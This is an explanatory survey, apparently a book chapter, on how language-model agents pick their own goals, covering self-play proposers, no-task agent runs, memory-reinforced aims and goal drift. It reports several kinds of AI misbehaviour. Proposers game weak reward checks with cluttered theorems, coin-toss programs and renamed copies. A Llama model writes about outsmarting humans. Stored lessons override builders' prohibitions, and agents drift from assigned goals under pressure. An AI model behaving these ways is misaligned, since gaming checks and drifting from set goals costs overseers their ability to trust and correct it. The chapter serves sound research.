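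The researchers tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The pool held 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 versions of those tasks with a number added, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks the agent always failed. They weighted each task by the agent's progress on it, with an extended version of the method Kanitscheider and colleagues had used in Minecraft. GPT-3 then received a description of the game, the tasks the agent did well and the tasks to classify as interesting or boring. If it classified a task as boring, the scaffold multiplied that task's weight by 0.001.

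This penalty is large enough that, if all 105 learnable tasks showed equal progress, a judge that sorted them correctly would raise the interesting ones' share of practice from 14% to over 99%.

| How the scaffold picked tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 |

These are medians of ten runs, and a task counts as learned at a success rate of 20%. The agent with the judge also learned more of the *boring* tasks, which it hardly practised. Presumably an agent that gets good at collecting wood can collect seven pieces without special training.

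GPT-3's judgments worked almost as well as those of an "oracle" that the researchers built for comparison. But the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, and their prompt included worked examples of such choices and stated that the ultimate goal was to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". Under those conditions, distinguishing "collect wood" from "collect 7 wood" is a fairly easy test of whether a model can judge what is interesting. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) have since found that models' choices of goals differ substantially from people's.

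In a second experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked them, without a fixed pool or worked examples. In one exchange, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick anything up, and GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. A task pool that grows this way soon becomes too long for a prompt. In the follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the scaffold retrieves the most similar earlier tasks after each proposal, and a second model call judges whether the new task is different enough to be interesting.

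OMNI still relies on people to set the instruction to seek variety, the size of the penalty and the facts about the world that a check can use. The language model's sense of which tasks are interesting comes from its training, and the agent's record of success determines when it practises each task.

### Predicting progress over thousands of goals

Estimating progress takes repeated attempts at every goal, which is impractical when there are thousands of them. Gaven and colleagues addressed this with MAGELLAN, in which the agent predicts its own success. They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text-only world where the agent can grasp objects and grow plants, herbivores and carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects. "Grow lion" is impossible if there is no water, because growing a lion requires plants and the agent needs water to obtain them.

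The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only about 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals at random would spend 400,000 of its 500,000 attempts on impossible ones.

MAGELLAN has a second version of the agent's language model that reads a goal and estimates the chance of success, $C(g)$. Training on the outcomes of recent attempts keeps the estimate up to date. Because the model comes to represent similar goals similarly, success with one lion also raises the estimate for other lions. The scaffold keeps older versions of the estimator and calculates

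$$\text{progress}(g) = \left| C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g) \right|.$$

It then picks goals with probability proportional to this number. At first it ignores the number and always chooses at random, but by the end it does so only 20% of the time.

Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups of goals that reached 90% success in all four categories. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore category. It had 25,000 goals and averaged 20 attempts at each, too few to detect a trend. However, an agent whose builders had sorted the goals into groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. All the impossible goals were in one group, so this agent could dismiss them together.

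On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the hand-made groups, but its error for carnivores was 0.30. As with the cakes, the method also gives no priority to goals on which the agent is not yet making progress. At one point in training, every goal scored zero because the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no progress on anything else. It then depended on random choices to find something new.

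Gaven and colleagues call such agents *autotelic*, meaning that they invent, select and solve their own goals. In these experiments, MAGELLAN only selected goals from a list. The builders wrote that list, the language for stating goals and the test of success, and the agent's experience determined the order in which it practised the goals. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 248 million parameters, and the researchers advise against extending the findings to learning in the real world.

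### A proposer trained to set hard tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write tasks and to solve them. Different prompts make it act as a *proposer*, which sets problems about short Python programs, or a *solver*, which attempts them. The solver must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs the program to establish the right answer, so no person has to supply one.

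The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, apart from penalties for bad answers and formatting. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver tries each problem eight times. A problem it solves six times earns the proposer 0.25, one it solves twice earns 0.75, and one it never solves earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but by the formula a single success in eight earns more still, 0.875. Aiming for that is risky, though, since the solver may well fail all eight times. If its true chance of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ independent attempts, the average reward is

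$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, this is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. The proposer therefore does best to set problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, and to make them harder as the solver improves.

Starting from one trivial example program, a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way raised its combined score for coding and mathematics from 40.2% to 50.4%. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems.

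Most of the gain apparently comes from practising on checkable problems, even when the *proposer* is only prompted to produce them and not trained. In a test with a general-purpose model that began at 39.8%, the full method reached 46.8%, while prompting the proposer and training only the solver reached 45.4%. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeats this comparison with the coding model, where the proposer's reward added about two points on coding and nothing on mathematics.

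The model wrote the tasks, which Zhao and colleagues describe as "entirely self-generated", but the builders chose Python, the three types of problem, the prompts, a list of forbidden software packages and a rule that each program must give the same output when run twice. Within those limits, the proposer's training and the solver's current ability determined the content, which ranged from string puzzles to the area of a triangle.

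Training can also change the form of a model's proposals. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to longer tasks in which an agent acts in an environment. During training, the average number of subtasks declared per proposal rose from about 0.8 to 2.3.

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *Absolute Zero*, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues flag this as a safety concern. The proposer earns a reward for the solver's failures, which might encourage talk of outsmarting, but no part of the reward concerns humans. Zhao and colleagues report such passages only from Llama, which suggests that its earlier training contributed.

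### Tasks that earn the reward and teach nothing

A solver's success rate on a problem is a poor measure of what the problem teaches. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer for much longer than earlier studies had. It wrote theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When the reward depended only on the solver's success, the proposer drifted toward needlessly complicated statements. By the end, over 80% of its theorems concluded with a string of alternatives joined by "or", as in the invented example "$n$ is even, or $n^2 > 50$, or $n + 1$ is even". The clutter could make the solver fail often enough to earn the proposer a reward, although a proof of this example needs only the first and last alternatives and teaches very little.

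Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the *Guide*, which scores each problem for its relevance to an unsolved target theorem and for its clarity. The proposer's reward became

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

After 200 rounds with the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. To write the Guide's prompt, the researchers read generated problems, noted their flaws and told the Guide to give problems with those flaws lower scores. The reward therefore depended on a human-written prompt about good and bad tasks, like the one Voyager's builders wrote.

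A proposer can also exploit the way a system checks answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model set itself the problem of predicting a Python program's output. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The researchers removed the filter in some runs, and in some they replaced rewards based on the true output with rewards that didn't depend on it, such as rewarding the solver for agreeing with its own other answers.

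| Rewards for proposer and solver | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the true output | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Don't use the true output | 0.67 | 0.007 |

The model scored about 0.14 before training, so training without the filter made it worse. The proposer had filled the training data with programs whose output, like a coin toss, was unpredictable because it depended on things like the order in which Python stores a set. When the researchers switched to a miniature language with no such ambiguity, a solver rewarded for true answers stayed near its starting level without the filter. One rewarded for agreement still collapsed, because giving the same wrong answer every time earns the full reward.

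Running a program twice to see whether it gives the same output is a fairly weak check, because a program that in effect tosses a coin passes half the time. In *Absolute Zero*, the penalty for a rejected proposal is at least 0.5, which cancels what the proposer could expect to gain from such a program. For many goals, such as writing a good metaphor, there is no equivalent of Python to check the result. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that difficulty is ill-defined for these goals and that proposers tend to fall back on tidy, familiar tasks.

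*CompassPlay* replaces difficulty with an estimate of learning progress. For any solved problem, one can calculate the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which training on that solution would push the model's parameters. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient for its task, $g_{\text{task}}$, and the gradient for a set of reference problems, $g_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r = \cos(g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{ref}}).$$

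A value near 1 means practising the proposed task should also help with the reference problems. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, the model still practised only on programs. Its average scores were 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with *Absolute Zero*'s reward. The coding gain looks reliable, but the mathematics gain is about as large as the variation between the three runs.

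In theorem proving, the reference was the proof of a theorem shown in the proposer's prompt. The easiest way to match the reference's gradient was to propose the same theorem again, and by the 75th round 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed brought the rate below 0.5%.

### Whether a reward makes the goals less designed

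In the earlier notation, $g \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, a builder's prompt affects the goal through $x$, and a builder's reward affects it through $\theta$. The copying experiment shows how strong the reward's effect can be. With a reward for difficulty in the same set-up, fewer than 1% of proposals were near-copies by the 40th round, so the builders' choice of reward was enough to change nearly everything the model proposed.

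Yet the best argument that rewards leave more to the learner is that they can lead to goals like the renamed theorems, which nobody wanted and the builders can hardly be said to have designed. Voyager's builders asked for rare resources and better equipment, whereas the reward in *Absolute Zero* doesn't specify any kind of program. The same program may receive a reward of 0.75 early in training and zero later, because the solver has learned to handle it. Two learners under identical rules could therefore end up practising quite different things because of their own histories.

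However, a prompt's effect is limited by everything else the model has learned, while training on a reward changes the model until its proposals fit the reward. The reward's influence is also harder to see. In *CompassPlay*, none of the prompts given to the coding model contain any trace of the 32 mathematics problems that its tasks were meant to serve. Builders also monitor the results. When proposals turned into strings of "or" or renamed copies, the researchers called it a failure and revised the reward.

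For the systems built so far, the second argument seems stronger. The learner's history influences which acceptable task comes next, but the builders decide what is acceptable, and they have removed the surprises they disliked. One could test how much the builders' choices determine the tasks by training proposers from several base models with the same prompts, filter and reward, then comparing the tasks they write. If the tasks became more alike during training, the reward would be overriding the differences between the base models. Zhao and colleagues trained six base models in this way, but they mainly compared the models' scores.

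## What the language model contributes when no task is assigned

Comparing models in one fixed scaffold is most informative when the scaffold contains little guidance about goals. Voyager's prompt calls for rare resources and *Absolute Zero*'s reward favours hard problems, so any leanings of the model's own would be hard to see in either system. Szeider ran six models in the same program with no task, and they adopted different kinds of goals.

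### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider's program runs a language model in cycles. During a cycle, the model can store, look up and delete named notes in a memory that lasts for the whole run, and it can message a human operator, who replies. It has no other tools. When the model finishes its response, the scaffold immediately calls it again with a prompt that contains the history so far and puts the last response into a "reflection and plan" template. If a reflection is too similar to earlier ones (cosine similarity above 0.7), the scaffold alerts the model, though this rarely happened in runs of only ten cycles.

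Each model had three runs, for a total of 18. In seven runs, the agent carried out projects, such as designing a knowledge management system. In four, it ran small experiments to study its own workings, and in the other seven it theorized about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Theories about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
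| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Randomly reassigning these 18 labels would give three or more models the same label in all three of their runs only about 1.2% of the time, so the models probably do differ. But Szeider calls the behaviour of GPT-5, o3 and Opus deterministic, and three runs per model can't show that. A model that started projects only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of starting them in all three runs.

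Some of the labels are also debatable. Grok's one project was to engineer emotions as memory functions, but Szeider himself notes its philosophical undertones, and someone else might have counted it as a theory.

### From a knowledge base to an ant colony

In one of the o3 runs, a definite project grew out of a vague aim. The agent began with the objective, quoted earlier, of building a rich knowledge base, and chose the behaviour of ant colonies as its subject. Ants that find food leave a scent called pheromone on their way home. Other ants follow the strongest scent, and because the scent evaporates over time, the colony gradually settles on short routes. In *ant colony optimization*, a program uses simulated ants to search a network for good routes in the same way.

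In cycles 3 to 5, while going through the ways such algorithms fail, the model proposed a repellent pheromone to mark bad routes. It wrote pseudocode that divides a route's attractiveness by

$$1 + \tau_n^{\gamma},$$

where $\tau_n$ is the amount of repellent on the route and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the repellent acts. With $\gamma = 2$, a route without repellent keeps its full attractiveness and a route with 3 units keeps a tenth of it.

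The model then worked out when the method would be stable on a network with only two routes, and argued that the repellent could keep a learning agent away from dangerous actions. It wrote a Python simulation to test this. The agent couldn't run code, so in cycle 10 the model traced the program's steps in text. It predicted that the repellent would reduce failures, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

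The opening objective may only echo the system prompt, but ants appear nowhere in that prompt. Since o3 rarely wrote to the operator, the subject most likely came from the model's training. By cycle 8, the agent was taking much of its direction from its recorded history, since only its earlier ideas about a repellent gave it a reason to write that simulation.

### Were the aims spontaneous?

Szeider describes the behaviour as spontaneous. On a slide for his lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), he wrote that with no task, goal or audience, "whatever emerges comes from the model". This claim is too strong because it implies that the builder's text, the history and the environment contributed nothing.

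Besides the phrase about continuous exploration, the system prompt tells the agent that all activity must originate from it and that it "must proactively choose what to explore". Because the loop calls the model again whenever it finishes, this is in effect an instruction to start something, though it leaves the subject open. The scaffold also feeds every response back through a template for reflecting and planning. This seems enough to explain why all the agents came to reflect and plan regularly, which Szeider also counts as spontaneous.

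Builders can supply far more than this and still describe the agent as having no task. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts working by itself when its user has been away for over 30 minutes. It gets no explicit task, but it chooses from built-in routines for patrol and self-improvement, under a policy that lists what is off limits.

The environment also limited the agents' choices in Szeider's runs. The agents had a memory, an operator and a description of themselves, but no files, games or web pages. An agent told to explore had little to explore besides itself, so it is less surprising that eleven of the 18 runs were about the agent's own workings or nature.

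The agent's goals may also come from the operator's remarks. In one Gemini run, the agent began by asking about its purpose. The operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent has freedom, and that the agent had to generate its own goals. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. In an Opus run, the operator objected to a loose connection the agent had drawn with Gödel's theorems, and the agent moved on to more scientific topics. When the operator later remarked that he was mortal, the agent turned to how finitude creates meaning.

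The agents' own explanations don't settle the matter. The Opus agent, for example, wrote that it was "drawn to" the strangeness of its situation. John Lin's run for mayor gave one reason to distrust such reports, and Szeider's later work gives another. He gave four models an impossible task and had them rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7 as they worked. Some of the agents could use a tool that supposedly restored their equilibrium but only returned a reassuring message. After using it, they rated the task 1.17 points less unpleasant on average, although it was still impossible.

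A more technical worry is that Szeider used low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, which exaggerate a model's preferences. If one token is twice as likely as another at temperature 1, it is $2^{1/T}$ times as likely at temperature $T$, or 32 times at 0.2. A mild preference for projects could therefore look like a fixed habit.

But this explains less of the pattern than one might expect. Grok ran at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most likely token, yet it was the only model to show all three patterns. Its runs could still vary because small differences, for example in the operator's replies, can send later cycles in different directions. Szeider also lists GPT-5 at 0, but Molinaro and colleagues note that GPT-5's temperature is fixed at 1. If so, his setting had no effect, and GPT-5 produced three projects at an ordinary temperature.

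### The same models in other surroundings

Szeider's 2026 lecture still relied on the same 18 runs. The study closest to a large repetition is Kozachek and Srivastava's *Read and Ignore* (2026), which ran ten models in one scaffold at temperature 0.7, under three open prompts such as "Do what you want." The agents could read and write files, run restricted Python code and stop at any time. The files belonged to four invented workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing, and only the agent could change anything in them.

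In 80.3% of these 1,800 runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. Much of its activity was rereading files. Nachkov and colleagues saw their agent get stuck in the same loop. Philosophical reflection took up only about 6% of turns.

Kozachek and Srivastava counted how often models wrote something or set themselves a task, and compared these counts with those from runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder.

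| Model | Nearly empty folder | Workplace folders |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The other five models stayed below 5% in both settings. The ten models ranked similarly across the two (rank correlation 0.79, where 1 means an identical order). This is better evidence than Szeider's that a model has a stable disposition of its own, but it concerns whether a model sets itself any work and gives little indication of which work it chooses. Over half of Apertus's workplace runs produced only filler, such as a file with a few generic words.

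The agents' surroundings mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4's rate tripled when it had workplace records to read, while Llama's fell. In 32.4% of the workplace runs, the agents wrote that they needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% of the runs in the nearly empty folder. They may have treated records such as a hospital's staffing tables as somebody else's responsibility.

Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's program, it spent all three runs on experiments or theories about itself. In the workplace folders, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. What it does when left alone therefore depends a lot on the scaffold and surroundings.

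The AI Village, a public project in which agents share a virtual world and use computers, offers similar evidence. Its organizers usually assign a goal, but every few weeks they let each agent choose one. In one such week, described in AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document faults in the platform, and Claude Opus 4, which is closely related to the model that theorized so much in Szeider's study, played the number puzzle 2048. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes goals ranging from generative art to news digests.

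These reports are anecdotal, and a model wrote the summary of the first week. The agents also had months of shared history, and the organizers' messages partly steered them. For another free week, AI Digest (2025) told the agents not to continue with their previous goal, forecasting, and to pick "something entirely new", so an agent that would have liked to keep forecasting had to find something else. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* also points out that the Village isn't a controlled setting.

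The 2026 evidence on newer models is more limited. Changkun (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, describes repeatedly giving Claude a clean computer and no goal. He had expected random behaviour but didn't find it. Fortune (2026) reports on simulated societies that ran on different models. In the one run by Claude, 98% of votes on proposals were in favour. The agents on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes in 15 days. Those on GPT-5-mini committed two, but their society lasted seven days because they neglected their own survival. Agents in a society react to one another, so a small accident early on can grow into a large difference later. It would take several runs per model to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

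### Choosing among six potions

Open-ended runs are hard to score because someone has to decide what counts as a project. Molinaro and colleagues avoided this by giving every player the same six goals. In their game, the player chooses a potion to brew, picks two or four ingredients in order, and sees whether the flask fills. The player has to discover the one correct recipe for each potion. After 12 practice trials with assigned potions, the player chooses freely for 144 trials, then takes a surprise test on all the potions.

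They compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models. One of these, Centaur, is a model that other researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. To measure variety, they used the entropy of the choices,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of free trials spent on potion $i$. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for one who picks all six equally often.

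| Player | Repeats the last goal | Entropy | Success in free trials | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Centaur | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

In more than half of its runs, GPT-5 chose the same potion for all 144 trials. It usually found the recipe and kept brewing that potion, so it did badly on the test. Knowing one of the six recipes earns a score of 0.17, plus whatever guessing adds.

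Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure. I think a milder reading is possible, in which the instructions left the point of the game open and people and GPT-5 interpreted it differently. The prompt describes a game in which "you create potions" and doesn't mention learning every recipe. If the point is to fill flasks, GPT-5 played very well. People had no incentive to learn all the recipes either, but most of them tried several potions anyway.

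No such defence works for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its favourite was the first potion on the list in all 50 runs, and it kept choosing that potion despite failing nearly every time. Molinaro and colleagues count Claude among the models biased towards easy potions, but its preference for the first potion listed seems enough to explain this. Four of the six potions need only two ingredients, so choosing by position alone would select a two-ingredient potion about 67% of the time, close to Claude's 62%.

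The researchers then changed the prompt. They either told the model to reason step by step or told it that it was a university student taking part for course credit. The table shows how often the model repeated its last goal.

| Model | Original prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Student persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

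Molinaro and colleagues' conclusion that both changes had little effect holds for GPT-5, and neither change made the models choose much more like people. But Qwen switched potions far more often when it reasoned first, and Gemini did so under both changes, so the builder's text alters some models' habits in choosing goals more than others'.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 barely changed how often Claude and Qwen repeated their last goal, but it raised Centaur's repetition rate from 35% to 99%. So the low temperatures Szeider used could in principle have hidden a good deal of variety, depending on the model.

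On several measures, runs of the same model varied less than people did. In the test, the standard deviation of scores was 0.32 for people and 0.03 to 0.12 for the models. This is expected, since the 50 runs of GPT-5 share one set of parameters, while the 175 people have had different experiences. But success in the free trials varied more between runs of Qwen than between people, presumably because some runs found a recipe early and others never did.

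GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Centaur and Gemini showed similar habits in a different game, where players fill a fishing net with one kind of animal and lose their progress if they switch to another. People tend to persist too long with a kind that has become a poor choice. GPT-5 persisted even longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. Centaur gave up too early, and Gemini behaved much like people. Qwen had hardly ever changed potions, but with the nets it was about as persistent as people.

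Molinaro and colleagues also let GPT-5.4, a newer model, play the potion game through a web page like the one people had used. It repeated its last goal 84% of the time, with an entropy of 0.30, and often repeated ingredients that had just failed. This suggests that GPT-5's narrow choices weren't an artefact of playing in text, though one newer model from the same company is limited evidence about newer models in general. The result is relevant to OMNI and similar systems, which use language models to judge what people find interesting.

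### A key that opens nothing

Training can also pull an agent towards something when it already has a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, that was told to reach a goal square in a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

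They then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of 100 runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of those were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it had no preference, we would expect about half, although it might have favoured that side of the grid anyway.

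Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. That is plausible, but the builder's system prompt could also have contributed, because it explains what the symbols for the key and the door stand for. Renaming the object a spoon would be a simple test. If the agent then ignored it, the word "key" would be responsible, and researchers could check whether other models respond to the word in the same way. Because the study used only one model, it shows an attraction to the key that the assigned goal can't explain, but not how much that attraction depends on this model's training.

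### What swapping the model can isolate

In the earlier notation, swapping models changes $\theta$ but does not change the prompt $x$ for the first call of a run. If the goals then differ by more than chance, the difference must come from the models. In both the potion game and the workplace folders, the goals differed by much more than chance.

The size of the effect, however, depends on the prompt and surroundings. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to favor philosophical questions in one scaffold and clerical work in another. Kozachek and Srivastava could account for this better than Szeider because they ran every model with every prompt in every folder. They found that the choice of model made more difference than the choice among their prompts. Still, individual models' rates differed by up to 21.6 points between the nearly empty folder and the workplaces, and they warn that different wording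 also changes the rates.

Swapping models also can't reveal the effect of something all the models have in common. Szeider describes three runs in detail, by o3, Gemini and Opus, and the agent took up emergence in all three, even though the word isn't in the system prompt. Perhaps all three models learned from similar writing that emergence is what an artificial mind thinks about. Perhaps the invitation to explore freely suggests it, or the operator suggested it, as he may have with Gemini. Comparing the three models can't separate these explanations, because all three took up the same topic. So when two models choose the same goal, their training may still have contributed a great deal.

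After the first call, the histories begin to differ as well. By the tenth cycle, an o3 agent's prompt is full of text about ants and an Opus agent's is full of text about paradoxes, so their next aims would probably differ even if the same model wrote both. Szeider could have separated the model's influence from the history's, because he gave each agent's history to all six models after the tenth cycle. He instead used this setup to have each model rate its own conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as much as a person's).

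The ratings depended on both the model and the history. Given Claude Sonnet 4's histories, GPT-5 averaged 3.7 and Grok 9.3, but Grok averaged only 1.0 when given its own. Szeider did not ask the models to propose a next project, so the ratings don't show whether Opus would have finished debugging the ant simulation or dropped it for the Ship of Theseus.

History may matter more over longer periods. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents for months on Discord, a chat platform, to test whether they remained interchangeable copies of one model. At first, the agents did almost nothing except react to messages. After the researchers changed the scaffold to support self-directed work, most messages were spontaneous. What the agents wrote on their own initiative was nearly indistinguishable from one agent to another in early April but clearly distinguishable by mid-May, so ten cycles may be too few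 for such differences to appear.

Swapping one model for another changes everything about the model at once, including its size, its training text and the later training that made it helpful. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 turned every run into a project because their training favoured finishing tasks. This guess is reasonable, but testing it would require running two versions of the same model many times in the same scaffold, with that part of their training as the only difference.

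## Whether aims written to memory last or shift

Szeider's runs stopped after ten cycles, too early to tell whether the o3 agent would still have been working on its ants a month later. A scaffold can keep an aim going that long by storing it and adding it to later prompts, as with the Pokémon agent's notes. In many systems, the aim also gets stronger without anyone designing it to, because the agent acts on it and the records of those actions make the model more likely to choose it again.

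### How acting on an aim strengthens it

Ruth, the invented gardener from the section on Smallville, can show how this works:

1. On Monday, the scaffold retrieves Omar's request that she enter the flower show, and the model plans a morning with the dahlias.
2. Ruth carries out the plan. The scaffold stores it, along with observations such as "Ruth is watering the dahlias".
3. That evening, the model reads the recent records and writes the reflection "Ruth is devoted to her dahlias", citing those observations.
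4. On Tuesday, the query about Ruth's core characteristics brings up this reflection, so it enters the summary at the top of the planning prompt. The model plans another morning with the dahlias.
5. By Friday, the memory stream holds dozens of records about dahlias. If a researcher deleted Omar's request, Saturday's plan would probably still include them.

Suppose Omar never asked, and the model chose dahlias on Monday only because a gardener needs some task. The rest of the week could go the same way. Monday's reflection would exaggerate from one morning, but by Friday it would fairly describe how Ruth spends her time. A false statement about what an agent cares about can become true because the agent acts on it.

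In a simple model, chance alone can make an agent appear to have a settled preference. The agent's memory starts with one record of gardening and one of painting. Each day, the scaffold retrieves a record at random, the agent does what it describes, and the scaffold adds a record of that activity. Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn. After ten days there are 12 records, and every split from 11 gardening and 1 painting to the reverse is equally likely. In 6 of the 11 possible splits, or 55%, one activity has at least three times as many records as the other. If the agent chose by tossing a coin each day instead, the chance of such a lopsided result would be 11%.

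### Mistakes that last

A mistaken belief about the outside world can last if it keeps the agent from finding out that it's wrong, even though acting on the belief doesn't make it true. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a software interface always fails with a certain setting. The agent then avoids that setting, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. One remedy is to require every reflection to cite specific episodes. This would help with the interface, since the agent might have only one failure to cite, but not with Ruth, whose reflection could cite five real mornings in the garden.

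A mistaken lesson can also contradict the builders' instructions. In an illustration from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), the rules forbid an agent to pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. When such a payment fails, the agent may conclude that it took the steps in the wrong order and store advice to reorder them and try again. The scaffold would then keep supplying that advice, even though the builders prohibited the payment.

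Deleting a faulty rule from memory may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how such a rule shapes an agent's actions, and the model can then derive the rule again from the record of those actions. Their direct evidence for this is a correlation between earlier and later lessons. They also compared several kinds of memory on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, with three models. Averaged over these nine combinations of task and model, agents that stored only raw records of their attempts succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for agents that also stored lessons. This fits the idea that stored lessons do harm, although the lessons may have just taken up prompt space that more records could have filled. The researchers' own design, which writes lessons when a task needs them and then discards them, reached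 59.9%. It also chooses among several ways of using the records, which probably explains some of its lead.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) went through old logs of Reflexion running gpt-3.5-turbo on ALFWorld tasks. One task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 stored lessons were about a tomato and a microwave. They found 16 tasks on which the agent kept writing nearly the same lesson, and none of the 121 lessons for these tasks named the right object. According to the paper, every attempt began with the correct task description, but the agent ignored it.

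A score of exactly zero may come from a matching error. Dixit and colleagues took the right object from the name of each game file, so if the files and the logs were numbered differently, they compared the lessons with the wrong tasks. They also report that the agent needed 7.6 attempts on average to solve these tasks, which is odd if it was looking for the wrong object. In fresh runs, gpt-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 lessons. The memory-wipe test is more informative. When the researchers erased the memory before each attempt, gpt-3.5-turbo solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, though these had taken 7 and 8 attempts in the logs. It failed the other 14 even without memory. Two tasks are weak evidence, but they suggest that an agent can do better without its lessons.

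### Measuring goal drift

*Goal drift* occurs when the aim that an agent's behaviour serves changes over time without an instruction to change it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* by having agents manage a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks serve that goal and the others serve a competing one, such as profit, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

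The drift score compares a test run with an undisturbed run. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks when undisturbed and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. The researchers ran every test with 20 random seeds on four models from 2024.

In one test, the agents received news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no direct instruction to change goals. After 30 simulated quarters, drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents with the profit goal. Adding a reminder that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift for every model.

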